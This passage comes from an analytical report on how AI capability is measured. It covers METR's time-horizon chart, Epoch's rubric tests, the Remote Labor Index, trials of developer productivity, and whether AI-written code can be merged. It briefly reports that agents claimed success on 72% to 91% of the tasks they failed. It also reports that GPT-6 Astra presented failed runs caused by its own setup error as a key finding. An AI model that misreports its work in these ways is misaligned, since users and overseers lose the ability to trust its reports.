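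Other corrections can raise time horizons. METR ignores failed human attempts, on the grounds that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, included them and found that horizons rose by 28% to 47%, because a task that some people fail is probably longer than the times from successful attempts suggest.

### Critics of the chart and the defence of the trend

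Some critics think the chart teaches us little about work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR drew its human times from a small, biased sample of its own peers. METR's original paper concedes much of the first point, listing differences between its tasks and real ones that include automatic scoring, few limits on resources and no other agents to cooperate or compete with. Witkin also doubts that the benchmark shows anything of substance, but this evidence doesn't support going that far, since a model that passes more and longer programming tasks has improved at something. The objection is stronger against readers who treat the chart as a forecast of when AI will replace office workers.

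The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to the 50% success rate. His *Misplaced panic over AI progress* responds to claims that Claude Mythos had "broken" the chart by pointing out that 50% is a low bar and that the existing tasks leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%. An earlier piece by Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the technical paper for its careful qualifications but complains that METR's blog and tweets dropped them. If so, METR's later list of corrections partly addressed a problem that METR itself had created.

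Data from inside AI companies now offer a check on how well the chart applies to real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Since agents failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, a 50% horizon on this work would be no more than about four hours. On its own tidier tasks, METR had estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February.

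Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares 80% horizons and finds a much larger gap, with the METR-style figures 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The METR-style figures are converted from models' scores on a separate index of many benchmarks, not measured by METR, so the ratios include any conversion error. The ratios are stronger evidence against extrapolating the chart to real research than against the original test results.

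METR's main defence is that the most important number was the slope of the long-run trend, not the level of any single dot. The author writing for METR says it makes little sense to care whether one model is 10% or 20% ahead of another. The chart's vertical axis is logarithmic, so if METR's method made every horizon twice as long as it should be, the whole line would move up by one doubling and its slope would stay the same. Because the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, even sizeable errors in them have little effect on the doubling time.

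Outside checks mostly support this. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, although a systematic error in human times could move individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and they note that METR's model never uses release dates, so the method doesn't force the points onto a line.

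They do question whether steady doubling of the time horizon means steady growth in ability. When they estimated from the data how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans, they found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart.

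An error that grows with task length would also distort the trend. METR's author passes on a colleague's warning that METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025 because it has so few measured times for long tasks. ErnestScribbler could not rule out a related bias that would arise if METR had given the harder tasks to stronger professionals.

The defence of the slope doesn't help a reader who must decide about one model. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is more than four and a half doublings. That is about 32 months of progress at METR's original estimate of seven months per doubling, or 18 months at the four months per doubling that some accounts of the chart give. A regulator could accept the trend completely and still not know whether Sol had crossed a danger threshold in June 2026.

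METR published new results on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn that these capabilities are also becoming more difficult to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, the update adds more open-ended tasks and some that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the old set. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

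METR also tested judgement, which the older tasks mostly left out because they were scored automatically. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results support the critics who doubted that success on checkable software tasks would carry over to open-ended research. The longer tasks address the shortage of long tasks that left Sol without a usable estimate.

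## Office and freelance work: average quality and the share of work accepted

A program can mark most of METR's tasks as a pass or a fail. Office work usually needs a human judge, and evaluators must decide whether to give partly correct work any credit. In October 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported that the best models met 65% of the requirements for tasks its own staff do but failed every task. The 65% is an average rubric score, while the failures come from a pass threshold, which gives credit only for work good enough to use.

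### Epoch's tests on its own work

Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It made one attempt at each task, without human help.

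The rubric lists what Epoch would expect of an employee's work, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task to AI. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. When asked for a graphic, for instance, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to work from but crammed in so much information that the chart communicated little.

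Epoch's own headlines for these results give different impressions. In its 23 October newsletter, Epoch asked whether AI could automate its staff's jobs and answered "not yet". Three days later, it published an article by Hong and colleagues with the subtitle "Top models complete about two-thirds of our rubric on real work tasks." Hong and colleagues reject the conclusion that AI can do two-thirds of the work, under a heading that describes 65% as a failed task, but a reader who saw only the subtitle could easily draw that conclusion.

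For the next round, in November, Epoch reported the threshold result first. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) states in its summary line that none of six models met the employee standard. None met it on any task. That wording is harder to misread, but it leaves out a large difference between the two models in the title. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The verdict also depends on which standard is used, since two Claude models reached a contractor's level when analysing a data centre.

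### Why 65% of a rubric is not 65% of the way to automation

In an invented example, a short research report takes an employee ten hours. The rubric has ten requirements, and a model's draft meets seven of them.

| Requirement | Employee's time | Does the draft meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the template | 10 minutes | Yes |
| Is the right length | 10 minutes | Yes |
| Links to its sources | 20 minutes | Yes |
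| Has a correctly labelled chart | 20 minutes | Yes |
| Is clearly written | 30 minutes | Yes |
| Has code that runs | 1 hour | Yes |
| Uses the right data | 1 hour 30 minutes | Yes |
| Has an analysis that answers the question | 2 hours | No |
| Draws conclusions that follow from the results | 2 hours | No |
| Picks out the finding that matters | 2 hours | No |

The draft scores 70%, but the seven requirements it meets account for only four of the ten hours. Hong and colleagues suspect something similar in their own results. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled with the harder job of turning them into experiments someone could run.

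The requirements also depend on each other. Because the analysis answers the wrong question, an employee must rewrite the code, redraw the chart and revise the text, even though the draft earned credit for all three. This adds 1 hour 50 minutes to the six hours of missing work. If finding the faults takes another hour, the job takes 8 hours 50 minutes, so the draft that scored 70% saves 12% of the time. If finding the faults takes more than 2 hours 10 minutes, starting from nothing would be quicker.

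A single mistake can undermine a whole piece of work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the response length limit too low for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An editor who checked only the writing and the chart would have published a false result.

Readers also can't work out from a rubric score how often a piece of work will meet every requirement. If a model had an independent 65% chance of meeting each of ten requirements, it would meet all ten only 1.3% of the time. At 93% per requirement, it would meet all ten about half the time, so a moderate rise in the average could turn a tool that almost never produces finished work into one that often does. Real requirements aren't independent, though, because successes tend to cluster in the same attempts, as Grok 4.5's two scores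 on APEX-Agents suggest.

Epoch's average leaves out a basic chart-making task. Hong and colleagues removed it because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If 11 equally weighted tasks average 65%, adding a twelfth with a score of 100% raises the average to 68%. More importantly, it raises the number of tasks passed from none to one, so the claim that the models failed every task is true only of the tasks that remained.

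Removing mastered tasks makes sense if the aim is to find what AI still can't do. But if evaluators keep removing them, the average can stay at 65% for years while AI takes over more of the work. Readers who want to follow progress therefore need the list of removed tasks as well as the latest average.

### The Remote Labor Index: counting only accepted projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a freelance-work benchmark whose headline metric is based on a pass threshold. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, developed it with the data company Scale AI. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, its 240 projects came from 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork and include architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. The benchmark leaves out work that requires talking to the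 client, such as tutoring.

Three evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with what the professional delivered. The project counts as a success if a majority judge that the AI's version satisfies the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that succeed.

| AI system | Automation rate | Equivalent number of projects out of 240 |
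|---|---|---|
| Manus (best at launch, October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Jones (2025) reported the launch result for the news site Semafor under the headline *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*. Eight months later, the headline in The Decoder, a site that covers AI, was *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* at professional quality. The second headline reports a real change, but Fable 5 still failed about 84% of the projects, so the first headline could also have described the later result. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows three examples of Fable 5's work and notes that none would pass as finished.

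Scale Labs publishes no confidence interval for the automation rate. A standard calculation that treats the projects as a random sample gives an interval of about 1% to 5% for the launch result and 12% to 21% for Fable 5, so chance in the selection of projects can't explain the rise. The five-project gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could much more easily be due to chance.

Better models may not explain all of the increase from 2.5% to 15.8%, because the test conditions also became more generous. At launch, each project had a budget of $30. For the newer models, the Center for AI Safety raised it to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and allowed up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second AI agent that criticises each draft until it accepts the draft or the budget runs out, and found that this improved results. These changes make sense for measuring what AI can do now, but without running the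 older models under the new conditions, nobody can tell how much of the increase comes from better models.

Scale Labs reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every project fails. Two people who each approved a random 2.5% of projects would agree on about 95% of all projects, because both would reject most of them. Agreement on the few projects that at least one evaluator approved would be more informative, since those projects determine the score.

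### Missing projects and borrowed answers

Fable 5's automation rate was at first 16.1%. The Decoder reported that evaluators had judged only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. The percentages correspond to these counts:

- Leaving out the 22 missing projects gives 35 of 218, or 16.1%.
- Counting them all as failures gives 35 of 240, or 14.6%.
- Counting them all as successes would give 57 of 240, or 23.8%.
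- The completed figure of 15.8% is consistent with 38 of 240, which would mean that three of the 22 succeeded.

The provisional 16.1% was a good estimate because the missing projects turned out to be much like the rest, which nobody could have known beforehand. The most useful figure to publish beside it was the worst case, 14.6%. That was still well above the 8.3% for Opus 4.8, so the missing projects could change the exact rate but not the ranking.

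Scale Labs' documentation states that the leaderboard uses only the 230 projects it keeps private, but scores such as 6.25% and 4.17% correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240, not 230. The scores therefore appear to include the ten public projects, which developers could train on.

In more recent benchmarks, a second model sometimes completes a task. Some of Anthropic's models pass a request to a fallback model when their safety filters refuse it. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points in partial credit on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine that used a fallback. The exclusion probably didn't decide the result, since Fable would have needed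 to average about 75 points more on those nine tasks than on the others to close the gap.

Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* tests AI agents on office workflows that span several apps. In 260 of the 657 tasks, Fable 5.1's filter refused steps that Claude Opus 5 then handled. Zapier counts the tasks completed this way towards Fable 5.1's score of 31.4%. Excluding all 260 would have removed 40% of the test. Including them measures what a customer gets from the two models together, but the listed cost covers only Fable 5.1, so a buyer comparing price and performance would underestimate the cost of achieving that score.

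### An automated judge that ranked well and counted badly

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge. It opens both versions of a project in the relevant software, inspects them and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers tuned its threshold on four earlier systems until its overall approval rate matched the human evaluators' rate of 3.3%. They then tried it on two models not used in the tuning.

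| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge put the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but its approval rates were far too high. It approved 43 of 240 projects (17.9%), whereas human evaluators approved 15, so at least 28 of the judge's approvals were wrong. The tuning couldn't prevent this, because matching the total number of approvals for one group of models doesn't ensure that the judge approves the right projects, either for those models or for a new one.

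The Center for AI Safety attributes the problem to the judge's poor skill with professional software, a weakness it shares with the models it grades. One project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed, as anyone who opened the file would have noticed. As models get better at producing work that looks finished, a judge that relies on appearances will overstate their progress.

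A developer could still use this judge to choose between two versions of a model if the difference was large. An economist who used it to estimate how much freelance work AI could take over would get an answer two to three times too high.

### When to use partial credit and when to use a threshold

The best argument for partial credit is that it shows progress before any work becomes acceptable. In November, every model in Epoch's test would have scored zero on a count of tasks passed, which would have hidden the 17-point gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The Remote Labor Index had the same problem at launch, when all the models scored between 0.8% and 2.5%, so it also has an Elo score, a rating based on pairwise comparisons. Evaluators judge which of two AI versions of a project is closer to completion and which is better made. Newer models consistently ranked higher on this measure,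 even though almost all of them failed almost every project.

A threshold also hides differences that matter to someone who plans to finish the work by hand. Among the failed projects in the early tests, 45.6% were of poor quality and 35.7% were incomplete, with some overlap. A childish drawing and a good animation with a missing file both count as zero, but the animation may need only a few minutes' work.

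With few tasks, a threshold gives a very imprecise result. A model that could do 15.8% of work like Epoch's would still fail all 11 tasks about 15% of the time, if it had the same chance of success on each. "None met our standard" therefore describes the test accurately but is weak evidence that a model could do none of the work at Epoch.

The case for a threshold is that customers pay for finished work. Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark, gives zero on its main metric to any submission with a material factual error, such as an invented citation, because a lawyer can't file a brief that is only mostly accurate. Zapier likewise makes strict pass or fail its official score and uses partial credit for debugging and training. It is cautious about partial credit because agents can report success on tasks they failed. In one analysis of failed tasks, the agent had reported success in 72% of the failures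 for Opus, 84% for GPT-5.4 and 91% for Gemini, so a customer who trusted those reports would not know that anything needed repair.

Thresholds can also be too strict. The Remote Labor Index requires work at least as good as the professional's, but a client might accept something slightly worse for a much lower price. The 15.8% may therefore underestimate the share of these projects that clients would give to AI.

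The choice of tasks can matter more than the choice between partial credit and a threshold. In autumn 2025, the best system on the Remote Labor Index scored 2.5%, while Claude Opus 4.1 came close to parity with human professionals on OpenAI's GDPval benchmark. GDPval also had experts judge whether the AI's work was better than, as good as or worse than a person's. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* explains that the models did best where the prompt contained all the context and the output was clearly defined. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects were often longer and required video, audio or 3D files. GDPval was therefore more relevant to someone hiring an AI to write reports from supplied documents, and the Remote Labor Index was more relevant to an animation studio.

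Converting acceptance rates into time horizons wouldn't resolve the difference, because success on the Remote Labor Index didn't fall as projects took people longer. A company that wants first drafts needs to know how long a skilled employee takes to check and repair the AI's work, compared with doing the job alone, and neither a rubric score nor an automation rate measures that.

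## AI coding tools: passing tests, mergeable code and developer speed

In the METR study *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) timed experienced programmers working on their own projects with and without access to AI tools. The programmers believed that the tools had cut their working time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when the tools were available. METR could have led with either the slowdown or the programmers' mistaken belief, and it published an explanation of how it chose.

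### The 2025 trial

The 16 developers were regular contributors to large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then simulated a coin flip for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI.

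When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks took two hours on average.

The headline metric is the percentage change in completion time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI disallowed) − 1

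| | Change in time | A task that takes 60 minutes without AI would take |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured | +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%) | 71 minutes (61 to 83) |

If tasks take 19% longer, developers do about 16% less work per hour, because 1/1.19 is about 0.84. The usual shorthand, "19% slower", is therefore not quite right, and Becker and colleagues admit that "slowdown" is a mild abuse of language.

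Simply dividing one group's average time by the other's gives an increase of 34%. By chance, the coin flips had assigned slightly harder tasks to the AI group, judging by the forecasts developers made beforehand. Becker and colleagues therefore fitted a regression that adjusts for the forecast:

ln(time) = α + β × (1 if AI is allowed, 0 if not) + δ × ln(forecast time without AI)

The change in time is e^β − 1, which gives the 19%.

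Measuring the amount of code written would have suggested that AI made developers more productive. Developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use AI, although this difference was not statistically significant. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code, code changes or similar outputs and found gains of 14% to 51%. But AI can make code longer without making it do more, and developers can split the same work into more pieces. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by defining each task before randomly deciding whether AI was allowed, and by measuring time.

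Developers reported their own times, but screen recordings gave almost the same result. The recordings showed a 25% increase with AI, compared with 24% in the developers' reports on the same tasks. Unfinished tasks did not explain the slowdown either. Among developers who completed everything they had committed to, tasks took 21% longer with AI.

These checks support the measurement but not a general claim about AI and programming. Becker and colleagues list conclusions that their evidence does not support, including that AI fails to speed up most developers and that future systems won't speed up the developers in the study. The 19% figure applies to developers using early-2025 tools on large, demanding projects they already knew very well.

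### Later data, and why the experiment stopped working

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February 2026, METR reported that the original developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers took 4% less (interval: 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a time saving of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help most.

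METR regards these results as very weak evidence about the size of the effect, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said that a task AI could finish in two hours might otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

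Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length. AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest, so the true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds from the study four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the saving on the remaining six is only 8%. Random assignment can't correct this, because the developer removes the tasks before assignment. METR concludes that the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimate.

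METR's wording was also easy to misread. It described the result for the original developers as a "speedup of -18%", because in its formula a negative number means less time. In ordinary English a negative speed-up is a slowdown, so "tasks took 18% less time" would have been harder to misread. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming, states that the follow-up left the original group's estimate "essentially unchanged", although it had moved by 37 percentage points, from a slowdown to a speed-up. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, objected to posts that announced an 18% productivity boost, which had the direction right but omitted METR's warning that the data were unreliable. Even Domenic, a developer in the first trial, reversed the sign of its interval, giving it as roughly −40% to −2%.

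METR is considering several new study designs. Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, might persuade developers to accept whichever condition they are assigned. Giving everyone fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing their tasks, but they would no longer be doing their own work. Assigning each developer to use AI for every task or for none would make them less selective about tasks, but even more of the keenest AI users might refuse to take part.

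METR also surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Both can be true, because people take on different tasks once AI makes those tasks quicker to do.

METR gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code), each taking an hour. When AI halves the time for a pull request, the engineer switches to writing four documents and eight pull requests a day.

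- The old day's work now takes 6 hours instead of 8, a gain of 33%.
- The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI instead of 8, a gain of 50%.
- If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from 4 to 5.7, a gain of 41%.

If AI cut the time for a pull request from five hours to one, the three gains would be 67%, 200% and 124%. A company could report any of them as its productivity gain. Epoch AI uses the second kind of measure for OpenAI's Codex project, asking AI models to estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an engineer without AI. By METR's reasoning, this measure will tend to exceed the gain in value.

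METR also doubts that the increases reported in the survey are as large as respondents said. Seven respondents put the increase in the value of their work at ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may also be unrepresentative.

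### Which finding should lead

METR expected people to share the trial's main chart without the paper, so many would read only the chart's title. It considered two messages, "Developers Overestimate Speedup" and "AI Slows Down Developers".

The case for emphasizing the developers' overestimate over the slowdown was partly statistical. The lower end of the interval for the slowdown is only 2 points above zero, so a modest error could erase it. That same lower end is 22 points from the 20% saving that developers believed in, so it would take a much larger error to erase the overestimate. METR also expected the overestimate to apply in more settings, and suspected that the slowdown might not hold for other ways of working or future models.

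The case for stating the slowdown explicitly was that METR had measured it and trusted the measurement. "Overestimate" could also describe developers who expected to save 20% of their time and saved 10%, so a reader would not learn from it that tasks had taken longer. The slowdown was also in tension with METR's research on time horizons, which had shown rapid progress, and METR thought this made it particularly important to report the result clearly.

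METR chose to emphasize the 19% slowdown and added as much context as it could to the title and subtitle, including the developers' experience, the size and complexity of the projects, and the numbers of developers and tasks. It had learned from the reaction to its time-horizon paper, which many people took to be about all kinds of work. In the paper on the trial, the caption for the same comparison instead puts the overestimate of AI's speedup first and the 19% slowdown second.

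METR describes its decision as a balance between two extremes, one of which is to report only the conclusion that the researchers consider correct. That works only if their judgement is sound, and many at METR already believed that AI was advancing quickly, so playing down the slowdown would have favoured their own view. Their doubts about the slowdown have held up well, since the second experiment's estimates suggest a speedup. Their confidence that the overestimate would generalise has been tested much less. As of May 2026, METR knew of no study except its own first trial that had compared people's estimates with experimental results for the same people on the same measure. The researchers' preferred headline may still be right, but reporting it alone would have hidden the slowdown, which later data called into question.

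The other extreme is to publish the data and let readers interpret them. METR considered giving the chart the paper's neutral title, which names the subject but not the result, but decided that readers would draw their own conclusions with less knowledge of the study. A title with context did not prevent broad readings either. Fortune presented the trial as a challenge to the idea that AI makes workplaces more efficient, although it limited one sentence to "the context of the experiment". A trial of sixteen open-source programmers is weak evidence about workplaces in general. METR does not report testing the titles on readers, so it is unclear whether a neutral title would have done worse.

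METR was right to put the slowdown in the title, because a reader who learns only that developers were too optimistic can't tell whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. But the title could state both findings, as in "Tasks took 19% longer with AI, though developers thought they took 20% less time", which is no longer than many chart titles.

### Code that passes tests but is not ready to merge

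The slowdown was surprising partly because the same generation of models did well on programming benchmarks. In its August 2025 *Research Update*, METR examined one possible reason for this mismatch. It gave 18 tasks from two of the projects in the trial to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which worked without human help. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average.

METR graded the agent's code in two ways. It automatically ran the original developer's tests, which the agent could not see, and its staff read the code to judge whether the project could merge it (add it to the main version) without substantial further work. The agent passed the tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR staff reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions by hand and judged none ready to merge.

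The percentages METR published correspond to these counts:

| Problem | Submissions that failed the tests | Submissions that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 11 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| Too few tests of its own | 10 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| Missing or incorrect documentation | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| Formatting or similar errors | 8 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
| Other poor code quality | 7 of 11 | 2 of 4 |

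Every submission had at least three of the five problems. The tests were designed to detect only the first, and passing them made little difference to whether a submission had the other four.

METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a submission ready to merge, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. These are rough guesses by people who had not written the original code. None of the four submissions that passed the tests was ready to merge, but even if half of all the agent's test-passing submissions were, METR would find none in a sample of four about 6% of the time. The study therefore shows that code can pass the tests without being ready to merge, but gives little idea of how often this happens.

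### What maintainers accepted

A larger study followed in March 2026. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide what to merge, from three projects in SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of 500 real software problems, with solutions graded by automated tests. The maintainers reviewed 296 solutions by five AI models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5, without being told whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

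They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68%. METR treats 68% as the highest rate an AI could be expected to reach and divides the models' acceptance rates by it, so 34% becomes 50%. On average, the adjusted rates were 24 percentage points below the automatic scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

Together, these two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of problems and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. Maintainers rejected about 61% of the solutions that passed the tests before the adjustment and 42% after it. METR's summary describes the adjusted result as "roughly half". The adjustment is sensible, since maintainers evidently disagree about good human code too, but it is based on only 47 solutions. With so small a sample, the true rate at which maintainers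 accept human code could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, so a raw rate of 34% could be adjusted to anywhere from 62% down to 42%. METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty.

The gap between tests and human review therefore persisted with more tasks, newer models and real maintainers. The rise in submissions ready to merge, from none to about half, doesn't show that the models improved, because the second study used much smaller changes, averaging 17 lines of code instead of more than 500. METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests. In the first study, METR had judged submissions by the projects' full standards, and missing tests were the most common fault.

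The data also don't show whether the gap is growing. Maintainers' acceptance rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores, but this difference was not significant at the usual 5% level. It shrank to 4.1 points when METR included only models that had been the best available at release, and in one of the three projects acceptance rates rose faster than test scores. The gap had a clearer effect on the time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was about 50 minutes based on the automatic grader and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions.

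Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises a change after review, so METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of mergeable work. Clearer instructions might have prevented many of the style faults. A single rejected draft is weak evidence of what an agent can eventually achieve, but the rejections matter a lot to someone who plans to merge its code without reading it.

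Results from ordinary use look better than METR's, but the two aren't comparable. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents on GitHub and found that projects had merged 71% of them. OpenAI's Codex produced almost two-thirds of the sample and had a merge rate of 83%, while the other four agents had a combined rate of 51%. The GitHub pull requests were ones that somebody chose to open, in projects with different standards, and some of them went through revisions. METR counts one unrevised attempt at each of a fixed set of problems.

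Merging is also an imperfect measure of success. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged changes that AI agents had written to make software run faster. Nine produced no significant improvement or made performance worse. A maintainer's approval shows that one person found the code acceptable, but that person may not have measured its effect.

Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI warns that tests written for one change may reject a different solution that works. In METR's small check of solutions that had failed the benchmark's tests, maintainers found valid ones for only 1 of 27 problems, so overly strict tests cannot explain much of the gap there. A model may also pass the tests partly from memory. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that its material has entered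 models' training data.

Some newer benchmarks are designed to score code by maintainers' standards. For the benchmark in Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 maintainers defined "mergeable" for their own projects. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, reports that even the most capable models struggled to meet this standard. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* charts the benchmark's rubric score, which is zero for any submission that fails an essential requirement. The chart omits Cognition's separate pass rate, so it does not show the share of solutions ready to merge.

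### How high test scores and slower developers can both be true

A benchmark measures whether an agent's code passes tests, while the trial measured how long a person took to finish work that met a project's standards. An invented example shows how the two results can differ.

A developer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI. Asking an AI for a draft, waiting for it and reading it takes 20 minutes per task. A usable draft needs another 15 minutes of repairs, and the developer has to start again if the draft is unusable. Six of the ten drafts pass the tests.

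| | All 6 passing drafts are usable | Only 3 are usable |
|---|---|---|
| Time on usable drafts | 6 × 35 = 210 minutes | 3 × 35 = 105 minutes |
| Time on the other tasks | 4 × 80 = 320 minutes | 7 × 80 = 560 minutes |
| Total | 530 minutes | 665 minutes |
| Compared with 600 minutes without AI | 12% less | 11% more |

The test score is 60% in both cases. In this example, the developer needs at least five usable drafts in ten to save time.

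Evidence from the trial fits part of this explanation. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and all the developers reported having to modify the AI's code. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding everything. AI also slowed developers down more on tasks similar to work they had done before, which they could already do quickly, leaving AI less time to save.

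METR's repair estimates fit the slowdown less well. If a draft needs 42 minutes of repairs and the whole task takes a person 78 minutes, starting from the draft should save time unless reading it and working out what is wrong takes more than 36 minutes. Those two steps would have to take about 51 minutes to make the task 19% slower, or about 93 minutes in total. In the trial's screen recordings, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it, which is roughly 12 minutes of a 93-minute task. The agent study and the trial used AI differently, so the numbers need not match. But poor mergeability alone does not account for the slowdown, and METR's repair estimates may be too low.

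Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: excessive optimism about AI, developers' familiarity with the code, large and complex projects, unreliable AI output, and undocumented knowledge of the project. They found evidence against six and could not rule out the other ten. They call this analysis speculative because they varied only whether developers could use AI and their subgroups were small. For example, it remains unclear why developers kept using tools that slowed them down. They may have been too optimistic about AI, or they may have found it more comfortable to work with. Some found the work less tiring with AI, and 69% continued to use Cursor after the trial.

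It is also unclear whether skill with the tools affects how much AI speeds developers up. The only developer thought to have more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor was about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer, who had been slower with AI, reported more than 100 hours of experience. With both included, the apparent speedup for developers with more than 50 hours fell to about zero.

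The trial also didn't count the hours that colleagues spent reviewing the code, only those that developers spent on their own tasks, including changes after review. *Vibe Coding* cites data from the software company Faros AI on 22,000 developers, in which review time and bugs grew several times faster than individual output. Those data are observational, so AI may not be the cause, but they show how a developer could save time while the team as a whole spent more. METR suggests comparing how long AI agents and people take to produce a finished change, including review and revision.

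## A biology laboratory trial: no significant effect on the main outcome

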